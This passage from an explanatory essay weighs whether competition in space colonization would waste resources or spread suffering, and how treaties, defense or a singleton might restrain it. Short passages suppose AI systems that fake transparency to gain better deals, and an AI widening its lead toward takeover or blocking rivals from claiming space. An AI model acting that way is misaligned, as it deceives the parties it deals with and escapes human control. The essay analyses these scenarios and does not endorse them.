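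Colonists who fell behind would hurry to catch up and would skip slow projects, such as building enough collectors around a star to catch most of its light. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. This might be why a survey of 230 nearby stars found that local matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. But he admitted that slower colonists might come later and use what the first wave left. If they moved at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, they would have covered less than half its volume at any given time.

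The model is about speed and waste. Hanson didn't estimate how much of the universe's resources the race would use up, and the formula doesn't depend on whether anyone can feel. To conclude that the race would lead to suffering, one would have to add premises 4 and 5. Selection for speed would support premise 5 only if misery made colonists faster.

### A trillionth slower

In 2012 Carl Shulman argued that agents who value welfare would lose almost nothing in such a race. He imagined two neighboring civilizations that start colonizing an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts, like Carlsmith's, care only about expansion and produce much less welfare or even create suffering. In line with the strategy-stealing assumption, the Eudaimonians could race almost as hard as the Locusts and build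 their happy societies later.

To do this, their probes would need an extra instruction. A probe that can copy itself already needs an AI system, star maps and factory designs, which might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman guessed that the instruction might increase the amount of data by a billionth. Since a probe also needs engines, shielding and tools, the instruction might slow travel by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind the Locusts, or about four days at nearly the speed of light, and differences in the distances between stars would matter far more than this delay.

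The universe is expanding, and more distant galaxies recede faster, so probes can reach only those within some billions of light-years. The race therefore has to end while the Eudaimonians, who fall behind by a trillionth of the distance travelled, are still only slightly behind the Locusts. In a long enough race, even that lag would be fatal. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts could surround them.

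Shulman also expected that copying mistakes would be very unlikely to change the Eudaimonians' values during the race because of error-correcting codes, which Bostrom had considered for copied minds.

Some waste would remain. Locusts behind the front might dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that helped the leaders travel a trillionth faster for a short time. The Eudaimonians would copy the more useful of these projects early on, when a little extra speed could still win many stars, and stop as the unclaimed stars ran out. If the two groups split the reachable universe evenly and without waste, the outcome could be half as good as the Eudaimonians having all of it.

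In the comments, Hanson agreed that a group with a large share of the initial frontier could end up with a large share of the unburned resources. But he said it would first have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis for other purposes only once that oasis was too far back to affect the race. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human with that much patience.

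Some versions of good values don't meet the condition. *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) uses a simple model that compares civilizations to parasites living on a host planet. In the model, a more sustainable approach makes interstellar colonization much slower, if it happens at all. People who think it is wrong to strip a star system, even for a good cause, would lose far more than a trillionth of their speed.

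Another commenter worried that stars might be hard to defend, which might force the Eudaimonians to put all their resources into weapons. Shulman answered that interstellar distances are large. If threats did make long-term plans impossible, a civilization could still use its resources quickly.

The same commenter asked whether the probes themselves would suffer. He suggested that total welfare might be negative if running out of energy felt like starving to death and the later happy societies were small or inefficient. Shulman pointed out that probes are mostly fuel, engines and shielding, which leaves little room for computation, and the commenter conceded that he had probably been too pessimistic.

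Hanson's seed numbers show why people who give more weight to suffering may not be satisfied. Suppose each of a galaxy's 100 billion stars launches a trillion seeds, and nearly every seed contains a single mind that dies in distress. That makes about 10²³ painful deaths. By Bostrom's estimate of 10²⁵ minds per star, the happy residents of a single star could outnumber the victims a hundred to one. The galaxy would be overwhelmingly happy and still contain an astronomical amount of suffering. Copying the Locusts' methods could cause this suffering, though designers could avoid it by building seeds that feel nothing.

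### Life on the frontier and behind it

Hanson returned to the subject in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 book chapter about our descendants a million years from now. He estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of them. Those at the frontier would spend almost nothing on luxuries and live as hard a life as most wild animals or past subsistence farmers. But he thought they could still find "value, nobility, and happiness", because a tough competitive life would seem normal to them. He gave no further argument for this, and Groff and Ng's work shows how little anyone can infer about welfare from how hard life is in nature.

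Only a small part of the population would live at the front. Most of the settled universe would lie far behind it, and the chapter describes that region very differently from the 1998 paper. Hanson still thought colonists who cared only about the race would leave behind little except wreckage and empty colonies. But if even a few people stayed at each oasis, or at a few rare ones, they would soon fill the whole region. Selection would only weakly oppose leaving people behind, because colonists could divert a tiny fraction of their resources to it and remain competitive for a long time.

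Hanson also assumed that defending a developed oasis would take far fewer resources than conquering it. The first to stay would therefore keep it, and their habits would shape the region long after the front had moved on. He thought those habits might be fairly arbitrary, because the race wouldn't have selected for any particular way of staying put.

This weakens premise 3 considerably, because selection for speed would determine who reached a star first but not what the settlers did with it later. They might build Shulman's happy societies or something horrible. Hanson expected local competition to favor some kinds of settlers eventually, but didn't try to work out which.

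Even at the front, selection would work only with enough generations and lasting differences among the colonists. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), a later paper that Hanson co-wrote, allows that such selection may have only a tiny chance of driving any one civilization to keep expanding rapidly. That would be enough to explain what astronomers might see, since the rare civilizations that expand are the most visible, but it gives us little reason to think our own descendants will be among them.

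### How much speed resources can buy

A race could still be ruinous if the winners had to burn most of what they reached. Wei Dai and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about whether they would in a recent online exchange, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. Greenblatt thought a civilization could send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed with a very small fraction of its resources, so burning more wouldn't help. Dai answered that the energy a probe needs rises without limit as it approaches the speed of light, and that racers would have to turn almost everything nearby into fuel to stay ahead.

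Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives a formula that helps here. Suppose a civilization makes a fraction *f* of its resources into probes and converts the rest into energy with perfect efficiency. The probes then travel at

v = c√(1 − f²)

where *c* is the speed of light. The table applies this to 100 units of resources and probes that weigh one unit each. It ignores the fuel they need to slow down.

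| Share used as fuel | Probes launched | Speed, as a share of light speed | Years to cross 1,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 86.6% | 1,155 |
| 90% | 10 | 99.5% | 1,005 |
| 99% | 1 | 99.995% | 1,000.05 |

Going from the second row to the third takes 11 times as much fuel per probe and saves only five years out of 1,005. Dai was right that the fuel needed rises with speed, but another participant in the exchange replied that beyond a certain speed, going slightly faster brings no meaningful advantage. Dai accepted that this seemed right.

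A five-year lead could still decide who gets a particular star, since the first to land takes it. But physical limits would probably stop the contest before it used up everything. Near the speed of light, thin interstellar gas hits a probe like a beam of radiation, and dust grains explode on impact. According to Sandberg, a cube one meter across would reach the melting point of iron at a speed that works out to about 99.7% of the speed of light. A long, thin probe could go faster, but no probe made of ordinary matter could keep gaining speed indefinitely by using more resources.

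Sandberg concludes that a fast expansion would use only a tiny fraction of the resources it could reach as fuel. By his figures, the mass and energy of one solar system could send thousands of tons of probes toward each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe, at about 96% of the speed of light.

Spending resources immediately to travel as fast as possible can even be a mistake. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups from the same solar system race to a star 200 light-years away. The first has 80% of the resources and flies straight there at 83% of the speed of light, arriving after about 240 years. The second can reach only 55% of the speed of light, so a direct flight would take about 360 years. If it first collects resources from nearby stars, it can launch much faster probes and arrive after 214 years. The richer group could use the same plan and win, so in an open race between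 equally skilled groups, starting wealth matters more than a desire to consume resources quickly.

Dai had another argument for large-scale waste. Once extra speed stops helping, racers can still send more colony ships and warships. He imagined two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each player's share of the second galaxy equals its share of their combined spending, so player A ends up with

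U = (0.5 − a) + a / (a + b)

where *a* and *b* are what the two players spend. A keeps spending until another unit would win less than it costs, and B does the same. They both stop at 0.25. Each ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy, although an agreement to divide the second galaxy would have given each a whole one. Together they have burned a quarter of everything.

The result assumes that extra ships always win extra territory. If spending more than 0.01 of a galaxy on ships won nothing more, each player would spend 0.01 and end up with 0.99. A bigger prize increases the waste, and players competing for two new galaxies would each spend all they had. Sandberg adds that racers who have reached the speed limit may launch more and more probes as "lottery tickets". So the number of useful ships could matter more than the resources needed for speed, and nobody has a good estimate of that number.

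Another participant in the exchange used to think Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race would waste most of a galaxy's resources, but lowered the probability to about 30% after looking into it. The participant noted that a civilization might use up most of the starlight emitted during the race and still lose less than a millionth of what the stars would eventually provide.

Greenblatt expected racers to avoid most waste by negotiating, since he thought few would have locust-like values. Dai replied that even successful bargaining could favor the reckless. In his example, racer A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and mutual ruin at 0, while racer B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. Either can take a gamble that has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If neither gambles, each has a 50% chance of winning.

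A knows that B would rather gamble, worth 1.8 to B, than take the even chance, worth 1.5. If A waits for B to gamble, A can expect only 1.2. If A gambles first, it can expect 1.8. Surrender gives A a certain 2, so it surrenders. The agent that cares less about ruin wins without either agent burning anything. For s-risks, this may matter more than the fuel, because it favors agents with a particular moral defect.

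Sandberg doesn't think a race would be harmless either. Once colonies are too far apart to coordinate, bad rules or a lack of rules could lead to massive waste. Most of the value of resources may come from saving them for the very distant future, when a colder universe would allow far more computation for the same energy. He cites an estimate that using them too early could reduce the computation they allow by a factor of 10³⁰. Colonists might have to use their stars at once if they feared that a rival would take them.

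### Toads and beetles

Biologists have watched selection act at the edge of spreading populations, such as the cane toads introduced to Australia in 1935 to control insects in sugarcane. The toads' invasion has sped up severalfold, and toads at the front have longer legs than those in areas settled long ago. The fastest toads arrive first, so they mostly breed with one another and pass on their speed.

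A wild invasion can speed up for reasons other than evolution, such as easier terrain, so researchers have tested the effect of evolution in the laboratory. In *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, Weiss-Lehman and colleagues (2017) started 57 beetle populations from one well-mixed source and let them spread. In 28 of them, the beetles at the front stayed there and bred. In the other 29, the researchers shuffled the beetles among locations so that fast ones couldn't gather at the front. The populations that could evolve at the front spread faster on average.

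Ochocki and Miller, in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable* (2017), found the same with bean beetles, which have a new generation every 30 days. The beetles spread along rows of identical connected patches, so differences in the landscape couldn't explain the result. In nine of the populations, the researchers prevented sorting by mixing all the beetles after they had moved.

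Both experiments support Hanson's central mechanism, because neither group of beetles was trying to win a race. In both, evolution at the front also made the speed of spread more variable. *Evolution is more repeatable in the introduction than range expansion phase* reports an experiment with 60 separate rows of flour-beetle habitat, in which evolution was less repeatable while the beetles were spreading than when they first arrived in a new environment. Chance has more influence when a few individuals start each new settlement. The character of a space frontier might similarly depend partly on which colonists got lucky early, and those colonists could be kind or cruel.

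The comparison with space fails in several ways. A slow toad can have much faster descendants, but a probe that flies at 99% of the speed of light can gain only about 1% more. Beetles have to breed at each patch before their descendants can move on, while a probe might fly directly to another galaxy. Sexual reproduction also mixes the beetles' genes, while engineers can copy a probe's instructions almost perfectly. Finally, a Eudaimonian could plan to move as fast as a Locust despite having different goals, and no beetle can plan like this.

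### Generations, copying errors and defense

The number of generations depends on how colonists spread. If they crossed a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in hops of ten light-years, they would need 10,000 generations. With a 1% advantage per generation, a faster type that started with equal numbers would outnumber a slower one by about 10⁴³ to one. In an earlier plan by Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, probes fly directly to every reachable galaxy and then send copies to the stars inside it. That takes two generations, so the same advantage would leave the faster type only about 2% more numerous.

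Longer journeys might require some stops, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. According to Sandberg, a probe travelling at half the speed of light could reach 86% farther if it stopped every billion years to accelerate again. Even stopping that often would add only a few generations over billions of years.

Copying errors matter more over many generations. Suppose everyone starts as a Eudaimonian, a small proportion of copies become Locusts each generation, and Locusts multiply 1% faster. The table shows the Locusts' share of the population.

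| Chance of turning into a Locust | After 10 generations | After 1,000 | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.001% | 68% | Nearly 100% |
| One in a trillion | Less than 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 86% |

Making copies a million times more reliable delays the takeover by about 1,400 generations. That would be more than enough for a civilization that crosses the universe in a few long flights, but not for one that stops at every star. The table also assumes that Locusts have a 1% advantage. If their advantage were only a trillionth, as in Shulman's example, they would still be only about 0.25% of the population after 2,500 generations at the higher error rate. Error correction also wouldn't prevent the changes through learning that worried Bostrom.

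The race ends when settled stars become easy to defend. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an online essay on space governance, guesses that attackers would have the advantage for roughly the first 20 years after someone reached a star. After that, the settlers could have a basic Dyson swarm, a vast collection of solar panels around the star, which would give them the advantage. The essay estimates that a fifth of their star's power would then be enough to hold off an attacker using the full power of a similar star.

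That ratio is a guess, but if it is roughly right, Eudaimonians who can survive the first few decades at each star can spend most of its energy on the lives they wanted to create.

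## Can competition be restrained without a single world authority?

If settled stars are easy to defend, their owners can ignore faster-growing neighbors, and premise 1 fails even without a single world authority. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi counts a strong defensive advantage as one of three conditions that could stop competitive pressure. The others are a world government and strong multilateral coordination, in which independent powers agree to give up practices that would help each of them compete. Assadi finds it hard to see what else would work.

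Guive Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes it in a direction almost no one would have chosen. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he explains that he means what people would have chosen beforehand. The people living in such a future will probably think it reasonable, as Hanson expects copied workers to do. An evolutionary future need not be bad, and not every kind of competition leads to one, since people set up elections and markets on purpose.

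### How farming replaced foraging

Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than foragers did, so their communities grew larger and tended to win when the two fought over land. If a valley can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers, the farmers don't need to be better fighters, because they would outnumber the foragers ten to one. The foragers can leave, die or take up farming. After thousands of years of such competition, nearly everyone farmed.

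Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers, and the writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it. Stone Age people had no way to hold a worldwide discussion, let alone enforce a decision.

He grants in the interview that no early farmer left a written account confirming this, and he offers the story only as plausible. If he is right, competition has already made life worse for most people once, without anyone intending it. The example would be much weaker if most foragers took up farming because they liked it.

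Modern countries seem to have more freedom. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and no rival has overrun them as a result. Assadi thinks this freedom may be temporary. Technology now changes so fast that a practice that helps a country in one century may be useless in the next, so selection has little time to act. He expects progress to slow once people get close to the physical limits of how well each task can be done. Even a 1% advantage could then last for hundreds of generations, which is long enough to marginalize a rival.

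### A lower bound

Assadi turns his three conditions into a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He doesn't give probabilities. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 60% chance that strong coordination also fails in that case, and a 50% chance of no strong defensive advantage if both are missing. Multiplying these gives 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18, so this reader should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 18% or more.

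The bound assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are missing. If people would still avoid that future in 30% of such cases, the 18% falls to 12.6%. The true figure could also be higher than the bound, because a world government might exist and do nothing about competition. The formula also leaves out extinction and takeover by uncontrolled AI. A 20% chance that one of those happens first would lower the 18% to 14.4%.

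Assadi rightly concludes that only someone very confident that at least one condition will hold can dismiss the possibility. But moderate confidence in each of the three conditions can justify great confidence that at least one will hold. If each has an 80% chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or less than 1%. However, the conditions may fail together. If distrust between the great powers prevented a world government, it would probably prevent strong treaties too. A reader who allowed for this might estimate the chance that all three fail as 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6%.

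Whichever condition holds also has to last. Assadi points out that a world government that broke up after a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time Earth has left. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a million years is a thousandth of that time.

### Agreements between rivals

In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, found a way to stop overfishing without help from the state. They limited the number of licenses and divided the water into spots far enough apart that the boats didn't interfere with one another. They drew lots for starting positions and moved along one spot each day, so everybody got a turn at the best places. The fishers themselves watched for cheats. Assadi takes the case from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that groups often solve such problems without a central authority. Countries have done so too, as when they limited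 CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

Drawing on the political scientist James Fearon's work on war, Assadi identifies two obstacles that rivals with more at stake face even if they are perfectly rational. The first is private information. Suppose two powers dispute 100 star systems, and a war would destroy 20 of them. If both agree that power A has a 60% chance of winning the remaining 80, A can expect 48 systems from fighting and B can expect 32. A split of 60 to 40 is better for both. But if each side has secret weapons and thinks its chance of winning is 75%, each expects 60 systems from a war, and no division of the 100 can satisfy both.

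Rivals could share evidence of their strength, but doing so often exposes a weakness. The United States can't easily show that its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack without helping an enemy plan one. Assadi hopes that zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might help. Reliable lie detectors might also let leaders show how determined they are, though he adds that technology could just as easily make deception more effective.

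The other obstacle is commitment. Even if both sides accept the 60–40 split, A's new systems make it stronger, and it can demand more next year. B may prefer to fight now, while it still has a 40% chance of winning.

One possible remedy is escrow, which Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed for climate treaties. Each country deposits a large sum in advance and loses it if caught cheating. Suppose a country gains 30 by cheating and the deposit is 50. If inspectors catch 80% of cheats, a cheat loses 40 on average and would do better to keep the treaty. If they catch only half, the average loss is 25, which is less than the gain, and the deposit would have to be more than 60 to deter cheating.

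Deposits work for agreements on fishing and carbon emissions but may not work for the competition Bostrom has in mind. A power that secretly removed its limits on copying could eventually become strong enough to seize its own deposit and everyone else's. Whoever held the deposits would have to be safe from robbery by any signatory.

### Inspectors that rivals build together

A treaty might work better if a machine enforced it. Bostrom and Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", robots that rivals design together to enforce their agreement. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't sabotaged the design.

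The Underhanded C Contest shows how hard that could be. Entrants write code that looks innocent to expert readers but does something malicious. In 2015 the organizers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative on a problem in which two countries have agreed to dismantle warheads. An inspector's program compares measurements of each object with those of a real warhead and, to protect secrets, reports only "yes" or "no". The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analyzed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could use this to get credit for destroying weapons it had kept.

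Assadi notes that this trick might have failed in a language that lets programmers prove mathematically what their code does. People could still misunderstand what they had proved.

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve the commitment problem by showing each other their source code. An AI could rewrite itself so that it had to keep a promise, then let its rival read the result. Assadi isn't convinced, because if such systems are much larger versions of today's neural networks, their code may be as hard for them to read as our brains are for us. They might redesign themselves to be more transparent, since trustworthy partners get better deals, but a system that convincingly faked transparency would get the same deals.

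Agreement is also easier when people have less reason to fight. Suppose a leader's satisfaction rises by one point each time her wealth grows tenfold, and death counts as zero. With a wealth of 10, she has one point. A war that would double her wealth but has a 20% chance of killing her is worth about 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 points, so she fights. With a wealth of 1,000, she has three points, but the same war is worth only about 0.8 × 3.3 = 2.64, so she does not fight.

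Assadi warns that this depends on present human psychology. Unrestrained competition might favor minds that never feel they have enough, and the locust is the extreme case. He also considers whether people's moral views will converge as they learn more, which would give them less to bargain over, but he leaves the question open.

An agreement among everyone who wants restraint won't be enough if outsiders can outgrow them. The members must be able to restrain outsiders too, and the more reliably they can do this, the more the agreement resembles a government.

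### Living out of reach

If groups could defend themselves well enough, they might not need an agreement to restrain competition. Farmers took over most of the good land on the major continents, but for thousands of years they couldn't sail to the most remote islands. Assadi suggests that this is why some people in the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, still live by hunting and gathering. The sea protected them from farmers who vastly outnumbered them.

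Better ships ended that protection, and a star that is safe from present weapons may not be safe from future ones. The distance between galaxies may offer more dependable protection. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel from one to another. Agents could compete as hard as anyone until then, as in Shulman's comparison, and afterwards live as they pleased, but they would have to put off most of what they valued for all that time.

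Nobody knows how many resources defense would require in the nearer future. One reader who commented on Carlsmith's 2025 talk thought space probably favors defense, but also raised a serious objection. The most efficient structures around a star may be enormous and too slow to dodge incoming projectiles. If a sturdier design collected only half as much of the star's energy, the owner would have to give up the other half to be safe.

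Defensive advantage also protects only what somebody already holds. It can preserve a happy society and still let locusts take every empty star.

### When a treaty becomes a singleton

A treaty strong enough to stop selection may be a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition. The agreement on CFCs is too limited to count. But suppose a treaty capped the copying of minds everywhere, required inspections of every large computer, and enabled its members to overpower anyone who left. It would meet the definition even if each member kept its own laws, language and leaders.

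Assadi admits that the line between a treaty and a world government is also blurry. He uses the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force. It is unclear whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789.

The table applies the two definitions to five arrangements.

| Arrangement | World government? | Singleton? |
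|---|---|---|
| Agreement to limit one chemical | No | No |
| Permanent alliance of all leading powers that enforces basic laws | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Every advanced culture comes to hold the same basic values | No | Yes |
| Government of Earth, with independent colonies nearby | On Earth only | No |
| Rival powers that nobody can conquer | No | No |

The alliance and the shared values show why Bostrom's claim that only a singleton can control evolution is nearly true by definition and has little bearing on world government. The last row is a real test of the claim. If each power is secure, a society that protects welfare can survive beside rivals that don't, without a single agency governing them all, though that society's share of all resources may shrink.

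The permanent alliance in the second row would solve the commitment problem by changing the parties themselves. In the general war that Bostrom imagines, coalitions might use mind-scanning and control over motivation to stop members from ever switching sides. Eudaemonic agents who had struck a good deal with the winners would then be safe from betrayal. But a coalition with cruel aims could use the same methods to keep its members loyal.

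### Whether one power could pull ahead

A singleton might also arise if one power outgrew the rest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%. He suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%, although growing by the same factor relative to the rest of the world would bring it to only about 75%. Even a 95% share might not be enough to create a singleton, since a poor country with nuclear weapons can deter a rich one.

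AI could widen the gap between a leader and its rivals if advanced systems improve themselves. The effect depends on the size of the lead and the speed of improvement. Suppose one AI is six months ahead of its rivals. If capabilities double every month, it is 64 times as capable as each rival. If capabilities double every year, it is only about 1.4 times as capable, and two rivals working together would be stronger.

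AIs that foresee a rival's lead growing into a takeover have good reason to join forces early. Such coalitions could, for a very long time, prevent any one AI from taking over. But a balance of power wouldn't protect welfare by itself, because each member would still have to keep up with the others. The balance could also break down in space, because an AI that stopped its rivals from launching probes could claim most of the reachable universe, even if those rivals survived on Earth.

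In a world of many AI systems, people can learn from their mistakes. If the first system has bad goals, its makers may do better with the next, whereas a singleton with bad goals might never be replaced. If attack isn't much easier than defense, a well-behaved majority can also contain a few dangerous systems, much as societies contain criminals. But competition may gradually make the majority behave worse too.

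### Enforcing laws across light-years

Torres, who writes about existential risk, argued in the Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) that no authority could police a settled galaxy. If war broke out on Gliese 581 d, a planet about 20 light-years away, the news would take about 20 years to reach Earth, and a ship flying at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 82 years to get there. News from the Andromeda galaxy would take 2.5 million years to reach Earth.

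Torres expects isolated settlers to evolve and modify themselves into new species that can't understand or trust one another. One species might arm itself only for defense, and its neighbor might think it was preparing to attack. Threats of retaliation wouldn't prevent attacks, because with billions of species a victim might not know who had attacked it. Torres concludes that people should delay colonizing space as long as possible.

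In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), the philosopher John Danaher points out that the argument shows only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. He thinks isolation would make war less likely, because people fight over things they both want, and colonies 200 light-years apart would have separate resources and little to do with each other.

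Milan Ćirković, an astronomer, goes further in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He expects defenders to have an overwhelming advantage, because they know their own system and can concentrate their forces while an attacker spends decades in transit. They could also destroy whatever the attacker had come to steal. Even if settlers held 99% of the galaxy's stars, about a billion would still be unclaimed. He adds that delays of years or decades are no worse than those ancient empires coped with, especially for people who live much longer than we do.

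Ćirković also argues, less convincingly, that digital minds would leave aggression behind because it comes from natural selection among animals. But he says elsewhere that an AI devoted to making spaceships would defeat one devoted to paperclips and leave more descendants, which is also selection and doesn't require biology.

Bostrom would solve the problem of distance by making police unnecessary. A singleton would send out only colonizers that fundamentally wanted to obey its basic laws, one of which would require them to pass this desire on to any descendants. As technology improved, they would have to check their descendants more and more strictly, so that the chance of disobedience approached zero.

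How fast the chance of rebellion fell would matter a great deal. Suppose a singleton founds 1,000 colonies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of turning against it, and the number of new colonies doubles every generation until they fill 10²² stars. If the chance stays the same, about 10¹⁶ colonies will rebel. If it halves every generation, the expected number of rebels is only about 0.06, but each of the last colonies must have less than a one-in-10²⁴ chance of rebelling. Error-correcting codes might keep copying mistakes that rare, but it is much harder to believe that minds that learn and change for millions of years would rebel so rarely.

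Bostrom would let the singleton delay wide expansion until it had the necessary technology. The wait could be long, and somebody would have to stop everyone else from leaving in the meantime. Torres's advice has the same difficulty, since a lasting ban on colonization would need an authority able to enforce it on Earth. Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, finds that governments have made almost no progress on governing space in recent decades, and is unsure whether they can do so in time.

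### Whether restraint is possible or desirable

Carlsmith also doubts that anyone has enough foresight to control competition for the whole future. Selection acts on companies, ideas and institutions as well as on minds, and it isn't clear which of these a singleton would have to control. A drift toward locust-like values could happen inside any system, including the singleton's own government. Like Bostrom, Carlsmith worries that preventing all such changes might also prevent people from learning or growing.

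It is also unclear whether people should want this much control. Carlsmith compares it to the mythical Cronus eating his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. People who call for restraint usually picture the version they favor, but they might get a totalitarian state, or something like a medieval guild that keeps newcomers out and lets its own work decline. Carlsmith points out that some of these controls might be necessary anyway, to stop sadists from creating victims or people from building weapons that could destroy everything.

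Assadi shares Bostrom's worry about permanent tyranny, and quotes Caplan's point that a world dictator could stay in power by forbidding anything new. Assadi thinks that promoting agreements may be more promising than promoting a world government. But he warns that if competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to stop competition by either means will probably fail.

Ćirković objects on moral grounds. He believes the worst atrocities in history came from attempts to impose uniformity, and he thinks it conceivable that every realistic singleton would be repugnant for this reason. He also complains that Torres describes the vast simulations of suffering that some colony might run but not the good that other colonies might do. That omission matters if happiness can make up for suffering, but someone who doubts that it can will still want to know who would stop the colony from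 running the simulations.

### Meeting civilizations that never held back

A singleton that controlled all of humanity's descendants could still meet rivals from elsewhere. Assadi recognizes that every such meeting would restart the problem, but leaves this out of his paper to keep the subject manageable. Ćirković argues against Torres that people who stayed on Earth would leave the galaxy to whichever species came next. Earth would also be an easy target if interstellar weapons were as powerful as Torres fears.

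After Carlsmith's talk, someone asked whether a civilization that had restrained itself would lose to aliens that hadn't. Carlsmith said it would probably lose, or have to join a wasteful arms race, if the aliens had spent their whole history maximizing power. But he guesses that life is so rare that no aliens are within reach.

If he is wrong, much depends on what a civilization has given up. One that limits copying and forbids cruelty can still put a large share of its resources into defense. If the guess in the essay on space governance is right and defense takes few resources, such a civilization can survive while being far less efficient than its neighbors. If attack is easier than defense, even a perfectly governed civilization might have to give up its restraint or risk conquest.
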